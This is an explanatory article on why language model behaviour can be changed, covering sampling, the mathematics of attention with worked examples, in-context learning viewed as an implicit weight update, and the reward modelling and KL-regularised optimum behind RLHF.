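# Attention and reinforcement learning from human feedback as explanations of why language model behaviour can be changed

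## How a language model writes, and where its behaviour can be altered

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each entry in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude around these models. A chatbot's behaviour is easier to change than that of most software. A user changes the reply by adding the words "reply formally" to a request, and a company changes the chatbot for all users by training the model further.

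Explanations of why a language model's behaviour can be changed usually involve two mechanisms. Attention is the part of the calculation that carries information from earlier text into each new prediction. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is training that makes an answer more probable when it gets a high score, where the scoring is learned from human preferences. Both mechanisms are real, but how much they explain is harder to say, partly because users hold many other beliefs about what a chatbot does with their words, and partly because "why can people change its behaviour?" is several questions.

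### From prompt to reply

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Germany, and the reply so far reads "The capital of Germany is". Raschka (2026) traces this example in a set of slides. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. The five words become 785, 6722, 315, 9856 and 374. One round of calculation on these numbers produces a new one, 19846, which stands for "Berlin". Software converts it back into text and adds it to the reply, and the next round starts with six tokens instead of five. A reply of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand rounds.

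The model converts each token number into a list of numbers, typically thousands long. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention step mixes in information from the lists of earlier tokens, and a second step transforms each list separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey with over 100 expert contributors, describes the result as increasingly abstract representations of the data, which the model learns in training and nobody codes by hand. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary.

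A language model's output depends on two kinds of numbers, which are often confused. Weights determine how the model turns input into output, and they stay fixed during ordinary use. Activations are lists of numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text. Changing "Germany" to "France" in the text changes the activations and the likely answer, but not the weights.

A score is not yet a choice. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

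*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. Raschka notes that in ten thousand draws "Berlin" would come up most of the time. Other sentences have several likely next words. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" are both likely, "sugary" is very unlikely, and a random number determines which word is chosen.

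*T* in the formula is the temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution. Three candidates with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9% at *T* = 1. The top candidate's probability rises to 87% at *T* = 0.5 and falls to 51% at *T* = 2. A second common setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of candidates whose combined probability passes a threshold, as the newsletter *Temperature, Top-P, and Why Neither Knob Is the One You Want* explains. With a threshold of 0.9 and *T* = 1, top-p removes the third candidate.

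The context is all the text the model receives in a given round. In a chatbot, it usually opens with a system prompt, an instruction from the company that runs the product. Mistral AI, a French developer, notes in its definition that end users do not see this prompt. The context also includes earlier messages, any documents the software has retrieved, and the user's latest message. Anthropic describes conversations through its programming interface as "stateless", meaning that the application sends the earlier turns again with every request. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe a newer beta feature that stores the transcript on the company's servers for a few minutes, so that each request carries only the new messages. This changes where the transcript is stored but does not add the conversation to the model's weights.

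The model's own output joins the context too. An early draw of "grey" or "overcast" therefore bears on everything after it. Developers now exploit this by training models to produce intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without such steps answered "a sugar cube". A reasoning system worked through a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, and settled on the coffee bean. (The comparison is only an illustration, since the two systems also differed in training.)

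### Where the weights come from

Before training, the weights are random and so is the output. Developers fix this by gradient descent. They give the model a passage and compute an error from the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The error is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. If the next token was "Berlin" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the error is 1.61; at 0.5 it would be 0.69. The training program then uses calculus to find a slope for each weight, which is the rate at which the error would rise as that weight increased. It moves every weight a small step against its slope, so that new weight = old weight − step size × slope. It repeats this over an enormous number of passages, and the model learns to predict capitals without a programmer entering a rule about them.

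A current model goes through three main stages of this.

- Pretraining fits the weights to predict the next token of a huge body of text, and yields a base model.
- Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on example answers that the model should imitate.
- Reinforcement learning has the model generate answers of its own and makes the ones with high scores more probable, whether the scores come from learned human preferences (RLHF) or from an automatic check, as with a sum that is either right or wrong.

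The first stage, pretraining, uses far more text than the others. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an openly released model that was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens, then given about 100 billion tokens of "mid-training" on science and reasoning material. The next stages were supervised fine-tuning, training directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The table of contents of *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open family of models, shows the same order. Companies also repeat the process, and according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep updating the preference data and the scoring models.

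The small training stages after pretraining affect behaviour more than their size suggests. Anthropic describes pretrained models as not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions, so what most people would recognise as a chatbot appears only after these later stages. They still change only the probability of each next token. *ReMiT* (2026) compared a model after supervised fine-tuning with one from the same line after reinforcement learning. In its examples, the later model gives much higher probability to words such as "First", "But", "So" and "Let", which connect the steps of a worked argument.

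### Places to intervene

Users can alter the context by typing a message, operators by writing the system prompt, and retrieval software by adding documents. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites a test of up-to-date factual questions on which retrieved text improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6–49.0% relative to the same model without it. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the test is fairly clean evidence that context alone can change a model's answers.

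Only someone with access to a model's weights can alter them. The developer has that access, and so does everyone else if the developer publishes the weights. Fine-tuning and RLHF update the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and the base model already carries the slant of its training text. These procedures therefore don't lay a removable filter over a neutral core, an idea that Lin, a psychologist, discusses.

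A change to the sampling rule, which is easier to overlook, can alter a model's text while the weights and context stay the same. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August, for example, that new Claude models would watermark their text to comply with European Union transparency rules. According to Raschka, the method uses a secret key and the last few tokens to seed the random numbers that determine the next token, which biases many small choices in a pattern that a detector with the key can find. The effect is limited because sampling selects among candidates that the weights and context have already made probable. Android Authority repeats Anthropic's example of Newton's "Principia…", where "Mathematica" is the only accurate continuation, so there is no choice for the watermark to bias.

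Users have recently lost much of their control over this step. According to Anthropic's reference for programmers, models released after Claude Opus 4.6 do not support the temperature setting. Anthropic also warns that on several older models a non-default temperature can make the watermark unreliable, as one would expect, since temperature and the watermark both affect the same draw.

The last place where behaviour can be altered is the software around the model. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes safety classifiers, separate programs that can decline a request on biology or cybersecurity, after which an application may automatically retry on another model. The user then gets an answer from different weights and may not know it. Tools can change a system's abilities just as sharply. Lin cites a score of 0.83 on a genomics benchmark for a model with access to gene databases,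 against 0.00–0.44 for models without tools. The scores come from different models, however, so this comparison is less clean than the retrieval one.

An outside observer can't easily tell which of these places a behaviour comes from. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, refuses certain political questions. Lin's review attributes part of the refusal to the weights and part to filters on the company's servers, which can interrupt or overwrite a reply. Researchers could work this out because they could run the weights without the app. They mostly can't do this with a closed model, so a refusal on the screen is weak evidence of its source.

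### Two routes to a formal reply

A user asks a chatbot to write a reply declining a colleague's dinner invitation. Suppose the draft has a 70% chance of opening with "Hey" and a 10% chance of opening with "Dear". If the user adds "reply formally", those chances might change to 5% and 80%. Once "Dear" is in the context, a formal second sentence also becomes more likely, and the rest of the letter largely follows from the opening.

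Now suppose the developer fine-tunes the model on several thousand requests paired with formal letters. When the user types the original request, with no mention of formality, "Dear" again has a probability of 80%. The model computes *p*(reply | context; weights), so the user's change to the context and the developer's change to the weights could produce identical letters.

In a new conversation, the instruction is no longer in the context, so the prompted model goes back to writing "Hey", whereas the fine-tuned model still writes "Dear" to this user and everyone else. A chatbot with product memory may save "prefers formal replies" in a user profile and insert it into later conversations. Lin classes such a profile as external memory, distinct from both weights and context. The profile works by putting the instruction back into the context each time, so the weights stay the same.

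The routes are less independent than the formula suggests. The instruction "Reply formally" works dependably because earlier training made the model follow instructions. Training also limits what an instruction can do. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) notes that a prompt often fails to override a model's default tendencies completely, especially for behaviour far from its training data. Fine-tuning is a more direct remedy, but the same paper calls it impractical for a service that has to switch between personas.

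The same text can come from different processes inside the model. In activation steering, researchers add numbers directly to the model's activations, which can change its style without instructions or training. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, analysed prompts as if they were activation steering interventions. They found that a prompt acts strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, a pattern that popular steering methods do not reproduce.

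### Three questions in one

People can change a language model's behaviour because its reply depends on the context and the weights, and they can change both. Current models use attention to take the context into account, but older recurrent networks also responded to earlier text, and many of them had no attention. Gradient descent changes the weights whether the training signal is a human preference or the next word of an encyclopaedia. So attention is one way for the context to affect the reply, and RLHF is one way to change the weights, but a model's behaviour could be changed without either.

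Explaining why a particular intervention had its intended effect is much harder. An explanation has to show why "formally" led to "Dear" and not to a paragraph on the history of etiquette. "The model attends to the instruction" is not enough, because it is true of both outcomes. When the intervention is training, it is hard to tell which stage caused the change. The difference between a base model and a finished chatbot reflects supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning together, so it cannot be attributed to RLHF alone. Some teams, including Instella's, publish the weights from each major stage, which makes attribution easier.

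Changing one behaviour can also have unintended effects on others. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) starts from the premise that drawing out one behaviour can make a model lose some of its other abilities, and Lin lists coverage, style and patterns of refusal among the things fine-tuning may disturb. Side effects can also be useful. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 developers trained their ordinary instruction-following model on reasoning examples because this improved its mathematics and code, and its answers did not get longer. Side effects are unsurprising under gradient descent, since the weights it changes to teach a model to write formal letters are also used for every other request, but this does not let us predict which side effects will occur.

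Each of these three questions needs its own evidence about attention and RLHF, because answering one does little to answer the others. If researchers switch off one part of a model and the formality disappears, they have learned something about why the instruction worked. To learn about side effects, they would also have to test the model's arithmetic, its refusals and anything else that part affects.

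## The mathematics of attention and what it implies

Attention carries information from a word in the prompt, such as "formally", to the position where the model computes the next token. The formula fits on one line, and a small case, easily worked out by hand, is enough to prove that changing the text can change the output while every weight stays fixed. We cannot tell from the formula which changes in the text will matter, or how much.

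### Origins in machine translation

Attention was first developed to fix a problem in translation software. The neural translation systems of the early 2010s mostly consisted of two recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and update a list of numbers as they go. One network compressed the source sentence into a single list of fixed length, and the other wrote the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this list was a bottleneck, since a sentence of fifty words had to fit into the same space as a sentence of five. Their system kept a separate list for every source word. Before producing each word of the translation, it scored these lists for relevance, turned the scores into weights that add up to 1, and took the weighted average of the lists.

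They tested this on English–French translation, training both designs on sentences of up to 50 words. The system with attention scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and the one without it scored 17.82. The system without attention also got much worse as sentences grew longer, which is consistent with the suspected bottleneck.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) then dropped the recurrent networks and introduced the transformer, a model in which attention alone carries information between positions. One motive was speed, since a recurrent network needs a thousand successive steps for a thousand words, whereas a transformer can process all the words of a training passage in parallel. Attention also connects any two positions in a single step, so the distance between words matters less. The original transformer had one half that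 processed the source sentence and another that produced the translation. Many later language models, including GPT-3, keep only the second half.

### Query, key and value

At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers *x* for each token. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head multiplies *x* by three tables of weights (matrices) to get three shorter lists:

- the query, *q* = *W*_Q *x*, which the head uses to compare this token with others;
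- the key, *k* = *W*_K *x*, against which the head compares the queries of other tokens;
- the value, *v* = *W*_V *x*, which is what the head passes on from this token.

Yan (2023), in *Some Intuition on Attention and the Transformer*, compares this to a library. A visitor arrives with a question (the query), checks it against the titles on the spines (the keys), and takes information from the books that fit (the values). The comparison is helpful if one remembers that the head takes a little from every book, in proportion to the fit, and that gradient descent, not a person, produced the query, key and value matrices.

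The formula for a whole text is

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one row per token. Each query and key has *d* entries. The raised T swaps the rows and columns of *K*, so that *QK*ᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results, so it is large when both lists have large entries of the same sign in the same places. Softmax, which also turns the model's final scores into probabilities, works here on one row at a time and gives each token attention weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by *V* then gives each token an average of the values, weighted by its attention weights.

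Vaswani and colleagues divided by √*d* because dot products of long lists tend to be large. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance *d* and a typical size of √*d*. Their heads had *d* = 64, so typical scores would be around 8. Softmax turns a gap of 8 between two scores into a ratio of almost 3,000 to 1, which leaves one token with nearly all the weight and makes the slopes used in training extremely small. After division by 8, the gap is 1 and the ratio is 2.7 to 1. (They offered this as a suspicion about why unscaled attention did worse with long lists, and did not prove it.)

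### A worked example: "the river bank"

This example uses the last token of "the river bank". The numbers are invented, and the lists have two entries where a real head would have 64 or 128. The query for "bank" is (2, 0). In each value, the first entry stands for "water" and the second for "money".

| Token | Key | Value (water, money) | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
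| the | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| river | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.77 |
| bank | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.19 |

The softmax computes the attention weights by dividing exp(0) = 1, exp(2.83) ≈ 16.9 and exp(1.41) ≈ 4.1 by their sum, about 22. (The weights in the table add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The water entry of the output is 0.768 × 1 + 0.187 × 0.5 ≈ 0.86, and the money entry is 0.187 × 0.5 ≈ 0.09. The head's output for "bank" is therefore (0.86, 0.09), which is mostly water.

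If we replace "river" with "loan", which has the same key (2, 0) but the value (0, 1), the scores and attention weights stay the same, but the output becomes (0.09, 0.86), mostly money. If the model had only two candidates for the next word, "flooded" and "lent", and used the output's water and money entries as their respective scores, "flooded" would have a probability of 68% after "river" and 32% after "loan".

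All the model's weights, including the matrices *W*_Q, *W*_K and *W*_V, are the same in both cases, and only the tokens passing through them differ. The term "attention weights" is unfortunate because these numbers are activations rather than model weights.

The popular heat maps of how strongly a model attends to each word show only where information came from, not how it was used. In this example, the heat maps for "river" and "loan" would be identical, although the two words push the prediction in opposite directions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows algebraically that these are separable parts of the calculation. *W*_Q and *W*_K determine where a head takes information from. *W*_V, together with the matrix that puts the head's output back into the model, determines what the head takes and what becomes of it.

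### Earlier tokens only, in a known order

When "river" comes before "bank" in a passage, "bank" can draw on "river" in a chatbot's model, but not the reverse. Before the softmax, the model masks later tokens by replacing their scores with minus infinity, and since exp(−∞) = 0, those tokens get a weight of exactly zero. Masking is needed because, in training, the model predicts every token of a passage in parallel, each from the tokens before it. If the calculation at "river" could draw on "bank", the model could predict "bank" by copying it, and would learn nothing useful for predicting a word that does not exist yet.

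Because of masking, the order of the text in a prompt changes what the model computes. If a user pastes in a contract and puts a question underneath, the model computes the lists for the contract's tokens without any influence from the question. If the question comes first, it can affect all of those lists. In both cases the reply can draw on the question and the contract, since both precede it. The mathematics doesn't establish which order gives better answers, so that has to be tested.

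A weighted average does not depend on the order of its inputs, so attention needs separate information about position. "The dog bit the man." and "The man bit the dog." contain the same tokens, and a single attention layer without position information would compute the same output at the full stop of each. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a list of sines and cosines of each token's position to the token's initial list. Some entries change quickly from one token to the next and others very slowly, so every position gets its own pattern. They also tried position lists learned in training, with nearly identical results.

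### Many heads, many layers and a running total

One head computes one weighted average per token, and softmax tends to concentrate that average on a few words. In Yan's example, "The chicken crossed the road carelessly", the words "chicken", "road" and "carelessly" all bear on "crossed", and a model with several heads can retrieve information from each separately. Yan is describing a model that can use words on both sides of a token. A chatbot's model can't use "road" or "carelessly" when it processes "crossed", so it would have to combine the three facts at a later token. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer and split the list of 512 numbers between them, which took about as much computation as one large head. GPT-3, from 2020, has 9,216 heads, with 96 in each of its 96 layers.

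Vaswani and colleagues describe the output of an attention layer as one long list. The program puts the results *r*₁, *r*₂, … of all the heads end to end and multiplies them by an output matrix *W*_O. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as cutting *W*_O into one block per head and adding up the pieces:

*W*_O [*r*₁; *r*₂; …] = *W*_O¹ *r*₁ + *W*_O² *r*₂ + …

The heads of a layer therefore work independently, and each adds its own contribution. The model does not replace the token's list with these contributions but adds them to it:

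new *x* = old *x* + *W*_O¹ *r*₁ + *W*_O² *r*₂ + …

Each token has a running total, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. It is the token's initial list plus everything the layers have added so far, and every later layer takes its input from it. In the example, suppose "bank" starts at (0.5, 0.5) and the output matrix leaves the head's result unchanged. The running total becomes (1.36, 0.59) after "river" and (0.59, 1.36) after "loan". A contribution stays in the total until a later layer adds something that cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads do this.

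After each attention layer comes a feed-forward layer, the step that transforms each token's list separately. In the original transformer it computes

*W*₂ max(0, *W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are matrices of weights, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are further lists of weights (biases), and max(0, ·) replaces negative numbers by zero. The model adds this result to the running total too.

Stacking layers lets information travel in stages. In "the muddy river bank", a head in one layer can add something about "muddy" to the total for "river", and a head in the next layer can carry the combination to "bank". Elhage and colleagues worked out what very small models can do at each depth. With no attention layer, a model can predict only from the current token, for example by learning that "Obama" often follows "Barack". With a single attention layer and no feed-forward layer, it can also adjust its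 prediction of the next word using pairs of the current token and one earlier token. Induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, appeared only in models with at least two attention layers.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that although contributions add up, this doesn't make the effect of each one predictable by itself. If someone adds a list *v* to the running total halfway up the stack, the total at the top does not just shift by *v*, because the later layers receive a changed input and so compute something different. Suppose one unit of the feed-forward layer computes max(0, water − money − 1). For "bank" after "river", water minus money is 0.77, so the unit gives 0. If the head's contribution were twice as large, the difference would be 1.54 and the unit would give 0.54. According to the note, adding lists to the total does often change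 behaviour in the intended way, as in activation steering, but the only support for such methods is that they work in experiments, and people are wrong to cite the architecture as the reason.

### Context as a temporary change of weights

*Learning without training* (2025), by Dherin, Munn and colleagues at Google Research, proves that, for a single prediction, the effect of context on a simplified transformer block equals a small temporary change to the weights of the layer after attention.

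The derivation takes a few lines. Let *A*(*C*, *x*) be the attention output for token *x* with context *C* in front of it, and *A*(*x*) the output for the same token alone. Call the difference δ = *A*(*C*, *x*) − *A*(*x*). The feed-forward layer starts by multiplying its input by a matrix *W* (the *W*₁ above). We want a change Δ*W* such that the altered matrix gives the same result without the context as the original matrix gives with it:

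(*W* + Δ*W*) *A*(*x*) = *W* *A*(*C*, *x*)

Subtracting *W* *A*(*x*) from both sides leaves

Δ*W* *A*(*x*) = *W*δ

and one solution is

Δ*W* = (*W*δ) *A*(*x*)ᵀ / ‖*A*(*x*)‖²

Multiplying the right-hand side by *A*(*x*) confirms this, because *A*(*x*)ᵀ*A*(*x*) is the squared length ‖*A*(*x*)‖², which cancels the denominator and leaves *W*δ. From this point, the block with the context and the altered block without it carry out the same steps on the same numbers, so they produce the same output.

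The word "bank" illustrates this. On its own, "bank" attends only to itself, so *A*(*x*) = (0.5, 0.5). Let *W* be a single row, (1, −1), which computes water minus money. The result is 0.77 with "the river" in front and 0 without it. The formula gives Δ*W* = 0.77 × (0.5, 0.5) / 0.5 = (0.77, 0.77). The altered row is (1.77, −0.23), which gives the same 0.77 when applied to (0.5, 0.5). For "loan" the change is (−0.77, −0.77). Altering two weights can therefore produce the same result as including "the river" in the prompt.

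Many other matrices would also satisfy the equation. Dherin and colleagues choose the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries. It has rank one, meaning it is one column multiplied by one row. In a layer of the size Vaswani and colleagues used, *W* has over a million entries, but the change can be written with 2,560 numbers. The change also has no effect on inputs at right angles to *A*(*x*). In the example, (1, −1) is such an input, and the old and new rows both give 2 for it.

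This basic version assumes a single block, a nonzero attention output, and no skip connection, which is the addition that keeps the running total. Real models have many blocks, all with skip connections. Dherin and colleagues extend the proof to a stack of blocks with skip connections by adding a second correction in each block, a change to the bias *b*₂ that makes up for the context's direct effect on the running total. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, pointed out that an earlier version covered only the last token and the first block, and that its skip connection did not match the one in standard transformers. They proved a version for any token and any block.

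Gemma and Llama, two widely used families of models with public weights, have no bias terms for the second correction to act on. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) therefore put the correction elsewhere. In Gemma, it goes into the scaling factors that multiply the layer's output. They also ran the test on real language models, which was not done in the other two papers. They asked a small Gemma model for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. Then they removed the request, altered the weights according to their formulas, and compared the next-token predictions, calculating new alterations for each token. If the two models disagreed, the altered model had to continue from the original model's token, so an early mismatch could not spread. At high numerical precision, the models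 chose the same token every time. At the lower precision common in practice, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and a more careful version of the calculation raised this to 100%.

There is little reason to doubt the equivalence, but it has limits as an explanation. The theorem applies the fact that any list of numbers that is not all zeros can be turned into any other list by some matrix. It holds for every prompt and every setting of the weights. Dherin and colleagues point out that this includes untrained weights, and that a recurrent network could replace attention. A model with random weights also "updates" itself in this sense when it receives a prompt, and then it writes gibberish. The theorem can't explain why a trained model makes good use of "reply formally", since it is equally true of a model that makes no use of it.

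The computer also never calculates Δ*W* when a chatbot answers. Researchers can calculate it, but they need δ, which requires running the model with the context first. Goldwaser and colleagues begin by recording what every layer does with the full prompt, so their method describes an effect that has already occurred and could not have predicted it. In their list of limitations, they warn that the equivalence does not show that a transformer actually runs such a learning procedure.

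Another limit is that the change depends on the token. *A*(*x*) and δ are different for "bank" and for the word after it, so each needs its own Δ*W*. No single altered set of weights exactly reproduces a prompt's effect across a whole reply, so this differs from the lasting changes that training makes. Dherin and colleagues looked for a single approximate change by fitting one matrix to the separate changes for up to 100 different tokens. The approximation improved as they used more tokens and also worked for tokens outside the fitted set. But they tested it on a one-layer transformer doing linear regression, where the prompt lists pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule and the model has to apply the rule to a new input.

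In *Learning without training*, Dherin and colleagues show that the successive weight changes, as the context grows token by token, can be written as steps of gradient descent. They note that any series of additions to a matrix can be written this way for a suitably chosen error. This result alone therefore doesn't show that a model learns from its prompt much as it learns in training, as the title suggests. Two of their other results are more informative. For a simplified kind of attention without the softmax, they chose weights by hand so that reading the examples in a regression prompt is exactly one step of gradient descent on those examples. This proves that a model could learn in this way, though not that training produces such weights. They also compared the temporary weight changes with real fine-tuning on the same examples, using a one-layer transformer and linear regression. Both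 reduced the error at a similar pace and moved the weights in similar directions.

That is suggestive for linear regression, but researchers still dispute whether examples in a prompt teach a language model something new or help it pick out a skill it already has. Dherin and colleagues cite evidence for both views in their literature review. One experiment found that giving the examples random labels did little harm to performance, which is hard to explain if the model learns from them. A later experiment found that larger models do learn switched labels from the prompt.

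### What the formula leaves open

In the worked example, "river" was important because its key matched the query. If the head had a different *W*_Q, so that the query for "bank" was (0, 2), the scores for the same sentence would be 2, 0 and 0. The word "the", which contributes nothing to the output, would get 67% of the attention, and the output would be about (0.25, 0.08). If every entry of *W*_V were zero, no context could affect this head's output. The formula is the same in all these cases. It allows context to alter the output, but whether a given piece of context does so depends on the trained weights.

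A head's attention to an instruction does not show that the model will follow it. Softmax gives every unmasked token a weight above zero, so every head attends at least slightly to every earlier token, including instructions that the model ignores.

The mathematics also does not show what any particular head in a trained model is for. Anyone with the weights of an open model can print *W*_Q and *W*_V, but the entries have no labels such as "water" and "money". Elhage and colleagues could translate some of these matrices into readable tables of words because they studied only models with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers. They said they had had much less success in understanding feed-forward layers.

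## The mathematics of learning from human preferences

An attention head makes good use of the word "formally" only if training has given it suitable weights, and RLHF is one of the procedures that set those weights. For an idealised version of RLHF, a short derivation shows that the final probability of each answer is its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this result, and the derivation doesn't show how training on one request affects the answers to other requests.

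### From backflips to text

Most people can recognise a good backflip, even though it is hard to write a formula for scoring one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such judgements to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. One neural network learned to predict these choices by scoring the behaviour in each clip. A second network, which controlled the robot or played the game, learned to act in ways the first scored highly. People judged less than 1% of what the trained systems did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to backflip.

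In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language models. They had a version of GPT-2 continue passages from books, and people picked the most positive and happy of four continuations. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, its continuations beat the original model's in 88% of comparisons. OpenAI used the same approach in 2022 to make InstructGPT follow instructions, and when it announced ChatGPT, it said the methods came from InstructGPT, as Lambert recounts in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

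### Collecting comparisons

Developers start from a model that can already answer questions, usually thanks to supervised fine-tuning. RLHF then has four steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts.
2. People read the answers to a prompt and choose the best one.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a score.
4. The developers train the first model, which they now call the policy, to write answers with high scores.

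Lambert reports that InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the last step. Developers often repeat the steps because the policy's answers drift away from the ones people compared, and the reward model becomes less reliable on the new answers. Ziegler and colleagues found that fresh comparisons during training were important for summaries but made little difference for cheerful prose.

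People compare answers instead of scoring them because consistent scores are hard to give, as Ziegler and colleagues noticed in early experiments. Comparisons are still noisy. When the researchers chose among four texts, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) reports that InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72% of the time.

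### From choices to scores

To get scores out of noisy choices, we need an assumption about how the two are related. Most RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two answers have rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

*P*(1 preferred to 2) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is 1 higher wins 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, of the time, and one whose reward is 2 higher wins 88% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. They also assume that people choose at random 10% of the time, since a distracted person can get even an obvious comparison wrong. This lowers the 73% to 71% and limits the win rate to 95%, however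 large the difference in reward.

The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final step, which produces one score for a whole answer instead of a score for every token in the vocabulary. Gradient descent trains it much as it trains a language model, except that the error is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the choice people made. Suppose people preferred a formal letter to a casual one, but the reward model scores the formal letter 0.5 and the casual one 1.0. It then assigns a probability of 38% to people's choice, and the error is 0.97. If training reverses the two scores, the probability rises to 62% and the error falls to 0.47.

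The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change them, so developers typically shift the scores to an average of zero.

The Bradley-Terry model puts all answers on one scale, which is a substantial assumption. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. No set of scores can represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The scale also hides disagreement. If half of the raters always prefer formal letters and the other half always prefer casual ones, the two kinds get equal scores, just as they would if no rater had a preference.

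### The objective and its optimum

Korbak and colleagues point out that if a policy is trained only to maximise average reward, the best policy would give the single highest-scoring answer every time. A chatbot trained to this point would respond to every request for a poem about autumn with the same poem, even if the reward model were perfect.

RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For one prompt, let π₀(*y*) be the starting probability of answer *y*, π(*y*) its probability under the policy, and *r*(*y*) its reward. Training tries to maximise

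*J*(π) = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))

where the sums run over all possible answers. The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Developers choose the number β, which sets the price of moving away. The penalty preserves variety, and it also keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain. Ziegler and colleagues relied on it for coherence too, since their raters had instructions to judge only the style.

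We can find the best policy without any training. Define a new set of probabilities

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*) / β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*) / β) over all answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

*r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*) / π₀(*y*)) + β log *Z*

If we put this into *J*(π), the terms with π₀ cancel, and what remains is

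*J*(π) = β log *Z* − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*) / π\*(*y*))

The term β log *Z* does not depend on the policy. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are equal. *J* is therefore largest when π = π\*, so the optimal new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward / β).

Suppose the letter declining a dinner invitation has only three possible versions. They open with "Hey", "Hello" and "Dear", and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

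| Letter | Starting probability | Reward | Old probability × exp(reward) | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hey" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| "Hello" | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| "Dear" | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At β = 1, *Z* is 0.60 + 0.82 + 0.74, about 2.15, and dividing each term by *Z* gives the fifth column. "Dear" has the highest reward, but "Hello" ends up slightly more probable because its starting probability was 0.3, compared with 0.1 for "Dear". Halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward, and raises the probability of "Dear" to two thirds.

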